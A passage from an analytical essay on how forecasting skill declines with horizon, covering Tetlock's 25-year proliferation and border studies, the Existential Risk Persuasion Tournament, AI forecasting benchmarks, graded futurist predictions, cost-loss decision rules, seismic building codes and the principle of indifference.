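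Comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question also has limits. Much of the improvement comes just before the question closes, when the outcome may already be in the news. A sharp improvement in the last few weeks is therefore weak evidence of how accuracy differs between forecasts made three years ahead and six years ahead. The set of questions also changes with the time remaining, even in a tournament where outsiders set them. Only questions that stayed open for more than a year can contribute to the Good Judgment Project's results at 375 days, and these may differ from questions that stayed open for two months.

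Asking the same people about the same variables at several fixed horizons avoids most of these problems. Tetlock's early tournaments came close to this design, asking about the next election and the next two elections, or about growth over two years and over five. The small drop in his table is therefore more informative than the PredictionBook data, which include many more forecasts, though his long-term questions may also have differed in difficulty from the short-term ones.

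### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A more recent tournament combined short-range questions with questions about the rest of the century. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how they forecast catastrophic risks, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other. They last updated their forecasts on October 31.

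*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that the organizers could score by 2025. These questions covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts did equally well, and the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

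Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one that expects no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

The typical individual had no skill against these benchmarks at a horizon of less than three years. That seems to support premise 2 at a much shorter range than its defenders usually have in mind. But the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. Someone with no skill by this standard could still have made serviceable forecasts for most of the 38 questions by predicting "no change" or "more of the same".

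The rules and the people were least useful where something changed quickly. The participants gave these probabilities to the AI results that actually occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
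| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters assigned a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%. A rule that predicted no change would have missed these outcomes too. A forecaster can therefore score well on average across many uneventful questions but fail on the few that matter most to someone preparing for a new danger.

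Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

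These groups of errors also show why 38 questions count as fewer than 38 independent tests. All four AI questions depended on the general pace of AI progress, so anyone who misjudged it was likely to get all four wrong. Dillon expects the same problem in most longer-range forecasts, because a pandemic or a change in economic growth can make many predictions wrong at once.

The organizers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. Participants disagreed about the chance of catastrophe by 2100, but the more accurate ones did not give consistently higher or lower estimates. Correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

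This result is weak evidence that short-run skill has no bearing on long-run judgment. With so few independent questions, luck strongly affects the rankings, and the groups of participants were close in accuracy. Both would push a correlation toward zero even if good short-run forecasters had better views about 2100. For now, though, scores on these questions cannot justify preferring either the superforecasters' or the experts' long-run estimates. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030, which will extend the test to about eight years.

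### AI forecasting systems

AI systems have improved quickly as forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions for scoring them. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores were better than the human crowd's but well behind those of a group of expert forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench.

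*The Copier Line* describes the dispute that followed. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objected that the human scores came from a single round of forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. That date also limits what the comparison shows about horizons, because any question from that round with a known answer by July 2026 had a horizon of at most two years. An overall ranking doesn't show how fast the accuracy of AI forecasts declines within those two years, and it cannot show how accurate they are at ten years.

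AI systems may eventually forecast with skill further into the future, as superforecasters did compared with ordinary volunteers. But researchers will still have to wait for the events to learn whether the forecasts were right.

### Extending the curve

Results like these give a cut-off date for forecasting skill only if we assume how the decline continues. The resolution of forecasts by Tetlock's experts fell from 0.027 in the short term to 0.021 in the long term. If we treat the short-term forecasts as looking 1.5 years ahead and the long-term ones as looking four years ahead, resolution fell by 0.0024 a year. If it kept falling by that amount, it would reach zero about 13 years ahead.

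The same two numbers also fit a decline of about 10% a year, which is closer to how skill fades for quantities that return to an average. On that curve, the experts' resolution would still be about 0.0085 at 13 years, nearly a third of its starting value, and would never reach zero. The non-experts' scores make this kind of extrapolation look even less reliable. On a straight line, their resolution would take about 30 years to reach zero, which would mean that people can forecast more than twice as far ahead outside their specialty as inside it. The differences are probably too small to support any such calculation.

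More data at short horizons would make the starting slope more exact, but it would not show which curve is right further out. Metaculus cannot yet help much. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* found only eight questions that could be scored five years before their answers were known. A loss of roughly a tenth of resolution per year fairly describes how Tetlock's experts did between about one and five years ahead. But using it to name a year in which skill ends requires assuming the shape of the curve over the years for which these tournaments have almost no scores.

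## The record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead

Tetlock's first project also included a few forecasts for 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues scored them in a paper on long-range forecasts, the final version of which was published in 2024. The data set is small, but it is the best available test of whether people can forecast world politics with skill more than ten years ahead.

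### The 25-year study

Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede. Tetlock picked these topics because they change slowly. He avoided questions that forecasters were bound to get wrong, such as who would be US president in 25 years, and questions that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

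Few of the events happened. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both forecast years, so these three countries account for five events in 42 questions, a 25-year base rate of 12%. Borders changed in nine of the 40 border questions, or 23%, including those about Sudan and about Russia and Ukraine.

The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with the score of someone who always forecast the base rate. That benchmark has an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how many of the events would happen. "Experts" are people who had studied or written about the topic professionally, and the others were well-educated generalists.

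| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Benchmark | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

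At 25 years, the proliferation experts' error was about half the benchmark's, a skill of roughly 50%. The non-experts' skill was about 20%. Across all three horizons, the experts' error averaged 0.034 and the non-experts' 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, so nearly all of the gap came from resolution, which was 0.046 for the experts and 0.023 for the non-experts. In their 25-year forecasts, the experts gave an average of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that didn't. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%, so the experts were not simply assigning higher probabilities to every country.

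The experts had no advantage over informed non-experts on borders. They averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups still beat the benchmark at every horizon, though their skill dropped from about a third at ten years to a little over a tenth at 25.

The forecasters' error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation. Some growth was inevitable on both topics, because more can happen in 25 years than in five. Between those two horizons, the benchmark's error rose by about 0.08 on each topic. The forecasters' error rose by roughly half that much on proliferation and by slightly more than 0.08 on borders. Since the benchmark's error rose by about the same amount on both topics, the forecasters' foresight did last better on proliferation.

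One forecaster's notes from 1997 suggest where the experts' skill came from. The forecaster described India and Pakistan as close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and North Korea as "5 to 10 years away", and North Korea held its first test nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few simple questions could reproduce much of the experts' judgment: whether the country has an active weapons program, whether it feels that its existence is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions or aid could change its mind. The answers can stay the same for decades, which may be why the forecasts held up.

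### How much the study can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Only four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 forecasters were experts on proliferation, and nine were experts on borders. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

The small number of events is a more serious problem. The researchers' significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations. But a country on the list in both years counts six times, and only three countries went nuclear. If North Korea's program had collapsed, the scores could have been quite different. The researchers did rescore the forecasts under some alternative histories. The experts' lead grew slightly when Iran was assumed to have acquired a weapon after 2008, and it shrank but did not disappear when an arms race was assumed across the Middle East.

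The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock told them to round down to zero any probability they thought was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, since answering 0% for an event with a 4% chance worsens the score very little on average. But it means the study cannot show whether anyone could tell a 4% risk from a 0.1% risk 25 years ahead, which is the kind of judgment planners need for rare disasters.

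Moderate meliorists, who expect some topics to stay predictable for longer than others, can point to the proliferation forecasts as proof that skill at 25 years is possible. Radical skeptics can reply that the researchers biased the test toward success by choosing slow-moving topics in a calm period, which Tetlock and colleagues concede. Skeptics can add that any newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. To test that complaint, the researchers scored only the harder cases, and the experts kept their lead. The narrowest version of this test covered only the three countries that went nuclear, so it would favor anyone who gave every country a high probability. The wider versions, which added Iran and then other suspected countries, are more convincing.

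Meliorists have to explain why expertise did not help with borders. They could blame the rushed conditions, but the proliferation experts were rushed too. They could argue more plausibly that the science of building a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession, but they would be offering that explanation after seeing the results.

Tetlock and colleagues want skeptics and meliorists to place bets before the next study. In their example, a skeptic expects experts to have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and a meliorist expects an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The experts' advantage on proliferation was 0.4, which is four times the skeptic's margin of error but only slightly above the meliorist's range. On borders the experts were behind by 0.08, which is within the skeptic's range.

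That bet is about experts, but premise 2 is about whether anyone has skill. One clear exception would disprove the claim that skill always runs out by ten years, and proliferation looks like one. We cannot estimate from the study how common such exceptions are, because its topics were not chosen at random.

### Nuclear war up to 2097

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The average answers were:

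| Period | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 1997–2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 1997–2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 1997–2097 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the experts have the better scores. This is weak evidence that they understood the risk better, because it rests on a single outcome and the lower forecast always scores better when nothing happens. If a war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had the worse score over the two periods, 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale. Forecasters who give a catastrophe a lower probability than the public does will score better every year until it happens.

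Experts and non-experts gave almost the same estimates for 50 and 100 years, so the experts' record would not help anyone choose between the long-run estimates even if it deserved trust. Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities than those who did not, and opinions about deterrence account for about 60% of the variation in the 100-year estimates. On average, the two groups held similar opinions about it. In their long-run forecasts, people seem to have been applying a theory of deterrence that the short-run results had barely tested.

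The researchers also tried to project accuracy on the other topics out to 100 years, by fitting this curve to the scores:

Brier score after *t* years = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/α)^(−β))

Here α is the horizon at which the score reaches 0.5, and β controls the steepness. On this projection, border forecasts stop being better than a constant forecast of 50% just after 50 years, while the experts' proliferation forecasts are still clearly better at 100 years. But the curve always rises toward 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong, so it must eventually cross 0.25, the score for a constant 50%, whatever the data look like. Real forecasters who lost all their skill could keep their score at 0.25 by saying 50%. The projected dates depend on the same sort of assumption about the curve's shape that makes it risky to extrapolate from the tournaments.

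### Why older forecasts are hard to score

Instead of waiting 25 years for each result, researchers could score forecasts published decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this for his 2019 review and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value. He found no study without serious flaws that scored a large and varied set of forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

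A precise forecast can still be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers who tried to score it had to decide what counts as a city and then estimate the number from figures for other years. Governments and other bodies may also stop collecting a statistic before the forecast's target date.

Even a precise, checkable forecast can be hard to mark right or wrong. Another forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, up 55% from 1975. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, up roughly 50%. A strict marker would call the forecast a miss, but it might still have been very useful for planning how much food the world would need.

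Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities, or used words like "likely" that people read in very different ways, so nobody can work out their calibration or resolution.

The forecasts also usually lack a benchmark, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a simple trend line (Muehlhauser suggests both), so nobody can tell how hard the questions were.

He adds that few forecasters had a strong reason to be accurate, since even the best-known exercises seem to have had no plan for checking the results. All this makes the historical record poor evidence for either side. The success rate might simply reflect how bold or dull the forecasts were.

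### The record on technology

Researchers have nevertheless scored large collections of technology forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether accuracy depended on the forecasting method and eight other attributes. They also rated how much interpretation each forecast needed before they could check it against events. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

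The work grew out of a review that Carie Mullins, a co-author of the paper, prepared for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the review found that extrapolating trends from data predicted the timing of events better than opinion did. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. This goes against a common impression, repeated in the forum post *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists judge what is feasible fairly well but expect it too soon.

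Muehlhauser then commissioned Mullins to repeat the exercise for long-range forecasts, and Mullins finished the study in 2018. Its plan was public in advance, which stops researchers from adjusting their methods to get a result they like. But Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from, and he was not convinced by how either study modeled a random guess.

Any claim that long-range technology forecasts are worse than random guesses depends on the range of dates the guesses are drawn from. Unlike Tetlock's early questions, a forecast that some invention will arrive in 1985 comes with no list of possible answers, so the person making the comparison has to choose a range. Suppose a forecast counts as right if it falls within two years of the true date, and 30% of forecasts pass. Someone guessing dates at random from a ten-year span would be right about half the time, so the forecasters would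 look worse than chance. Someone guessing from a 50-year span would be right about a tenth of the time, and the same forecasters would look three times better than chance.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they called "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain the difference from their data.

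If "very likely" meant 90%, and about 45% of the innovations arrived, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were terribly calibrated. Their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time. The list could still have been useful, because a reader in 1967 who halved the stated confidence would have had well-calibrated forecasts up to 33 years ahead. Everything on the list had the same verbal label, so it is impossible to tell whether the forecasts also had resolution, although the gap between computing and the other fields shows that there were differences to find.

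### Scoring the futurists

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) examines whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about technology decades ahead. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, was interested in the question because of forecasts about advanced AI. He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their fiction rather than the accuracy of their predictions, which reduced the risk of picking people who had merely been lucky.

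Arb searched about a third of the three authors' nonfiction for predictions. Its staff and contractors marked each one right, wrong, or ambiguous (a category that included near misses), and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions for 30 or more years ahead. The last column counts ambiguous cases and near misses as failures.

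| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out unclear cases | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, people would read documents on their phone screens, and ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the surface. On the predictions that Arb rated difficult, Asimov was right in 10 of 21 clear cases, Clarke in 14 of 24, and Heinlein in 1 of 17.

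*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb's own report, calls the three writers' predictions neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky calls their record "fine", but admits that he has no numerical standard and that others could read the examples differently. His argument doesn't need a high success rate, though. He thinks forecasts of transformative AI are worth taking seriously if they are about as reliable as Asimov's harder predictions.

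The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher in an essay the same year. Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions strictly as written. Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% right, followed by Ray Kurzweil with 7% and Michio Kaku with 3%. Several others had made predictions that were too vague to score or not yet due. An admirer using the same Wikipedia list had credited Kurzweil with 86%.

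Luu also objects to Arb's grading. Arb marked two passages as clearly right, one that only asks a series of questions about how computers might affect sports and another that says something "may well" happen. Luu thinks neither is a prediction, because nothing could have proved it wrong. Luu would also count near misses as misses, but accepts that the three novelists would still be well ahead of the futurists on the Wikipedia list under stricter grading.

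A small test by Jonny Spicer gives some idea of how much the scores depend on the marker. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles, using Arb's marking scheme. Of the ten predictions that both found, seven received the same score from the model and Arb. The model's scores were generally stricter.

Kurzweil's record seems to get worse with distance. Volunteers scored the predictions he published in 1999, and Karnofsky reports that about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Luu points out that the 2019 totals add up votes from volunteers who chose which predictions to score. If we average the votes for each prediction instead, only three of the 105 come out as "true". Kurzweil,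 who expected progress to accelerate, also made bolder claims for the later date, so we can't separate the effect of lost skill from that of harder questions, as is also the case with the forecasting websites.

To find out what good forecasters do differently, Luu compared the futurists with people who had predicted well. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, mostly over five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, largely by betting against people who expected something extreme. Luu concludes that deep knowledge of a subject helps and that applying one big idea to everything does not. That fits the record of the proliferation experts but not that of the experts on borders. Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, however, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison.

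Neither Karnofsky nor Luu can measure skill in the sense of premise 2, because neither has a benchmark. A forecaster who is right 10% of the time shows great skill if the predicted events each had a 1% chance, but one who is right half the time does worse than chance if the events each had a 60% chance. Karnofsky and Luu disagree mostly about how strictly to grade predictions and how much credit to give bold ones, so better data on the same predictions would not resolve their disagreement.

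### A century ahead

No one is known to have scored a set of century-long forecasts. Tetlock's nuclear-war estimates will be among the first when they come due in 2097, and they concern a single question. Lunsford and West used economic records going back about 150 years, but they tested statistical models, and only up to 50 years ahead.

The economists David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss the difficulty of long-range forecasting in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to the chapter, they argue that past data become less relevant as the horizon grows, feedback in systems such as the climate magnifies errors, and unprecedented events can overturn any projection. The essay argues that machine learning combined with local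 knowledge could do better, and cites a model of solar power adoption in Nigeria that outperformed older methods.

That example concerns a much shorter period. Without results from century-long forecasts, no one can measure human skill at that range or show that a new method improves on it. Bernard and Vivalt's reasons make it likely that forecasts for 2125 will be worse than forecasts for 2050, but they do not show how much worse, or whether accuracy declines as steeply for slow-moving matters, such as the number of nuclear powers, as it does for borders. Anyone estimating the probability of an event a hundred years away has to do so without a track record at that range.

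## What probability remains when skill is gone

Suppose the planners of a coastal town have records showing great floods in ten of 500 years, but can't tell which future years will be bad. They give every year the same forecast, so their forecasts have no resolution and no skill against the base rate. They still have a usable probability of 2% a year, although Premise 3 implies that they have none. That probability is about as good for 2070 as for next year if conditions on the coast stay the same.

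### The forecaster who always says zero

Under premise 4, the planners should give floods no weight, which in practice means planning as if the chance were zero. We can score that as a forecast. In the earlier example, where ten of 100 events happened, forecasting 10% every time gave a Brier score of 0.09, while forecasting 0% every time would give 0.10. Both forecasts have zero resolution, and the extra 0.01 is calibration error.

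In general, always forecasting zero worsens the Brier score by the square of the base rate. For an event with a base rate of one in a thousand, the penalty is one in a million, which is too small to notice. The *logarithmic score* is much harsher. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over all the questions. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

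| Forecast on all 100 questions | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite |

The infinite penalty reflects a real problem with zeros. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. A town that gave floods no chance could not revise that estimate, however alarming the reports from upstream. Norton (2008), a philosopher of science, adds in *Ignorance and Indifference* that a zero cannot represent ignorance. The probabilities of "flood" and "no flood" must add up to one, so giving a flood zero probability means being certain that there will be no flood.

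In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the country. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, he made 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes, and claimed an accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%. Forecasting "no tornadoes" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Critics attacked his scoring method within six months, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996).

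Finley's forecasts were still useful. *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian weather research center CAWCR, puts their improvement over random chance at 36%. Always forecasting "no" would score zero on this measure. The odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher when Finley forecast one than when he did not. Counting correct forecasts hides this because, when events are rare, it gives high scores to people who ignore the danger.

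Ignoring a risk implies something about its probability, even though people who do so may say they are declining to forecast rather than forecasting zero. A town that won't spend $1 million to prevent a $200 million loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 0.5%, and it may be right. But dismissing the risk means spending nothing however large the loss, which treats the chance as zero and is inconsistent with the flood records.

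### When a base rate is enough to act on

The 0.5% comes from the *cost–loss rule*, which meteorologists have used in some form since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it for someone who can pay a cost *C* to avoid a possible loss *L*. If the event has probability *q*, protecting costs *C* for certain, and not protecting costs *q* × *L* on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when

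*q* > *C* ÷ *L*

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 200, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. Someone who knows only the base rate will either protect every year or never protect, since no year looks different from any other. At a base rate of 2%, never protecting loses 4 a year on average and always protecting costs 1, so the town should put up its barriers every year. At a base rate of 0.2%, never protecting loses only 0.4, so the town should not put them up. It would be rejecting the barriers because they are too expensive, not because it had dismissed the risk, and a measure that gave the same protection for 0.1 would be worth buying.

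Skilled forecasts let people limit protection to the times and places where the danger is higher than usual. A hypothetical forecaster warns of 60% of floods and gives a false alarm in 5% of the years without a flood. The table shows the average yearly expense.

| Policy | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Always protect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Protect only after a warning | 1.66 | 0.21 |
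| Protect only before actual floods (perfect forecasts) | 0.02 | 0.002 |

At the lower base rate, the forecaster cuts the town's expense nearly in half. At the higher one, a town that relied on the warnings would do worse than one that ignored them and always protected, because even in years without a warning, the chance of a flood would be about 0.9%, above the threshold for protecting. So when a risk is common enough or the loss is large enough, a town can decide by the base rate alone and be no worse off for losing a moderately skilled forecaster.

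Real weather forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead from the European weather center ECMWF. They were worth up to 40% as much as perfect forecasts to users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3, but worth nothing to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Users with low ratios benefited more from probability forecasts because they could act on a small chance of rain.

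Richardson also found that a forecast with a low skill score can still be useful. For heavy rain with a base rate of 2%, the center's probability forecasts had a Brier skill of only 6%, yet they gave some users about 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. The Brier skill score amounts to an average over users with every cost–loss ratio from 0 to 1, and few real users have high ratios. The studies he cites found ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower should therefore act on even a 4% chance of rain.

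The rule assumes that people can quantify their losses and care only about their average expense. If one flood could bankrupt a town, the town would reasonably pay more than its average loss to protect itself, which lowers the threshold. The rule also assumes that protection prevents all the damage. If the barriers prevented only half of it, the threshold would double to 1%, though a 2% base rate would still justify them.

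### Building for earthquakes that nobody can predict

Seismologists are in much the same position as the town's planners. The US Geological Survey explains in *ShakeAlert* (2018) that an earthquake prediction has to give a time, a place and a magnitude. No scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the agency does not expect anyone to learn how in the foreseeable future. Instead, it calculates the probability of a significant earthquake in an area over a number of years and concentrates on making structures safer.

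US building codes use such probabilities to set how strong buildings must be. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) describes the method. Seismologists list the faults and zones that could produce earthquakes near a site, then estimate how often each one produces earthquakes of each size and how hard those earthquakes would shake the site. They combine these estimates to get the yearly chance that shaking will exceed any given level.

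In 1997 the experts who write the model provisions behind building codes chose a level of earthquake shaking that, for most of the country, has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 2,475 years. They wanted few buildings to collapse at that level. Engineers design ordinary buildings for two-thirds of it, because the experts believed that typical buildings could survive about one and a half times the shaking they were designed for.

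The 2% figure was a compromise. Engineers in the West, where strong earthquakes are fairly frequent, thought the cost of designing for shaking that comes once in 2,000 years or more was unjustified. In the East, a 500-year standard would have left cities unprepared for a repeat of the New Madrid earthquakes of 1811 and 1812. The experts chose the stricter standard for the whole country but capped the required strength near the most active faults. In some places near those faults, the calculated chance that a building will collapse within 50 years reaches 9.5%, compared with a target of 1% elsewhere.

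That 1% target dates from the 2009 provisions. A later committee considered relaxing it to about 1.5%, partly because seismologists had revised their estimates of how often large earthquakes strike around New Madrid. The committee kept the 1% target because the change would have left some eastern cities too vulnerable. In Charleston and New York, the earthquake that contributes most to the danger would have had about an even chance of exceeding the new reference level for some buildings.

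The experts weighed lives against construction costs when they set these standards, without knowing when any earthquake would come, though nobody calculated the standards from a single cost–loss ratio. The provisions require no earthquake design where expected shaking is weak enough. If seismologists learned to predict earthquakes, cities could evacuate in the right week, but until then they rely on strong buildings all the time.

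### How small yearly risks add up

A building has to survive every year it stands, so its designers need the chance of at least one event over its whole life. If the yearly chance is *f*, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *f*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance of at least one event is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

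A 2% chance over 50 years is a yearly chance of about 0.04%, or one in 2,475. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63.4% over a century. They note that people often mistakenly add the yearly chances, which gives 100%, or average them, which gives 1%.

| Chance per year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
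| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

The formula applies when the yearly chance stays constant and one year's outcome does not affect the next. Under those conditions, a longer horizon makes it harder to predict when an event will happen, but more likely that it will happen before the horizon ends. Ignoring everything beyond a skill horizon therefore leaves out the years that may hold most of the risk.

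Converting long-range forecasts into yearly rates is also a quick way to check whether they are consistent. In the 1997 survey about nuclear war, the proliferation experts' average answers for 10, 25, 50 and 100 years imply yearly rates of between 0.5% and 0.7%. That is close to what a constant risk would give, though this consistency does not show that the experts' rate was right. The non-experts' answers imply 1.4% a year over the first decade but only 0.5% a year over the century. The non-experts may have expected the danger to fade, or may not have raised their estimates enough for the longer periods.

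### Why ignorance does not mean equal chances

A forecaster without skill can still know how often an event happens. Low resolution only means that the forecaster has no useful evidence about particular cases. A life insurer cannot tell which of 10,000 healthy forty-year-olds will die this year but knows roughly how many will. Treating death and survival as equally likely for each person would ignore that knowledge.

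Some people have no base rate either. The traditional advice for them is the *principle of indifference*, which gives each outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The result depends on how they divide up the outcomes. Norton repeats an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, about a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Indifference among the three gives France a probability of 1/3. Merging Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles" raises that probability to 1/2.

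The same problem arises with quantities. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz discusses a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimeters. The chance that the next cube has sides shorter than 1 centimeter is 1/2 if we treat all lengths as equally likely, but 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely, because a 1-centimeter cube has one-eighth of the largest volume.

Norton gives a case where we have no reason to prefer one description over the other, because the two are symmetric. A glass holds wine and water, with at most twice as much of one as the other. The probability that there is more water is 2/3 if we treat all ratios of water to wine as equally likely, but 1/3 if we treat all ratios of wine to water as equally likely.

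How time is divided into periods matters just as much for long-range risks. Someone with no idea whether a disaster will happen this century might say the chance is 50%. By the same reasoning, the chance is 50% for each decade, which compounds to 99.9% over the century.

Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance, because a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible, and in every combination of such outcomes. That person could not calculate an expected loss, so premise 3 would be true for them. But their ignorance would not support premise 4, because they would have no more reason to plan for safety than for disaster. Planners are rarely that ignorant, and usually know something about how often similar events have happened, though it can be hard to choose which cases to count.

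### Spreading belief over a hazard rate

A planner may know that a disaster is rare but not how rare. The planner can then use a *diffuse prior*, a starting distribution spread widely over the possible values of the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the disaster happens if it has not happened yet.

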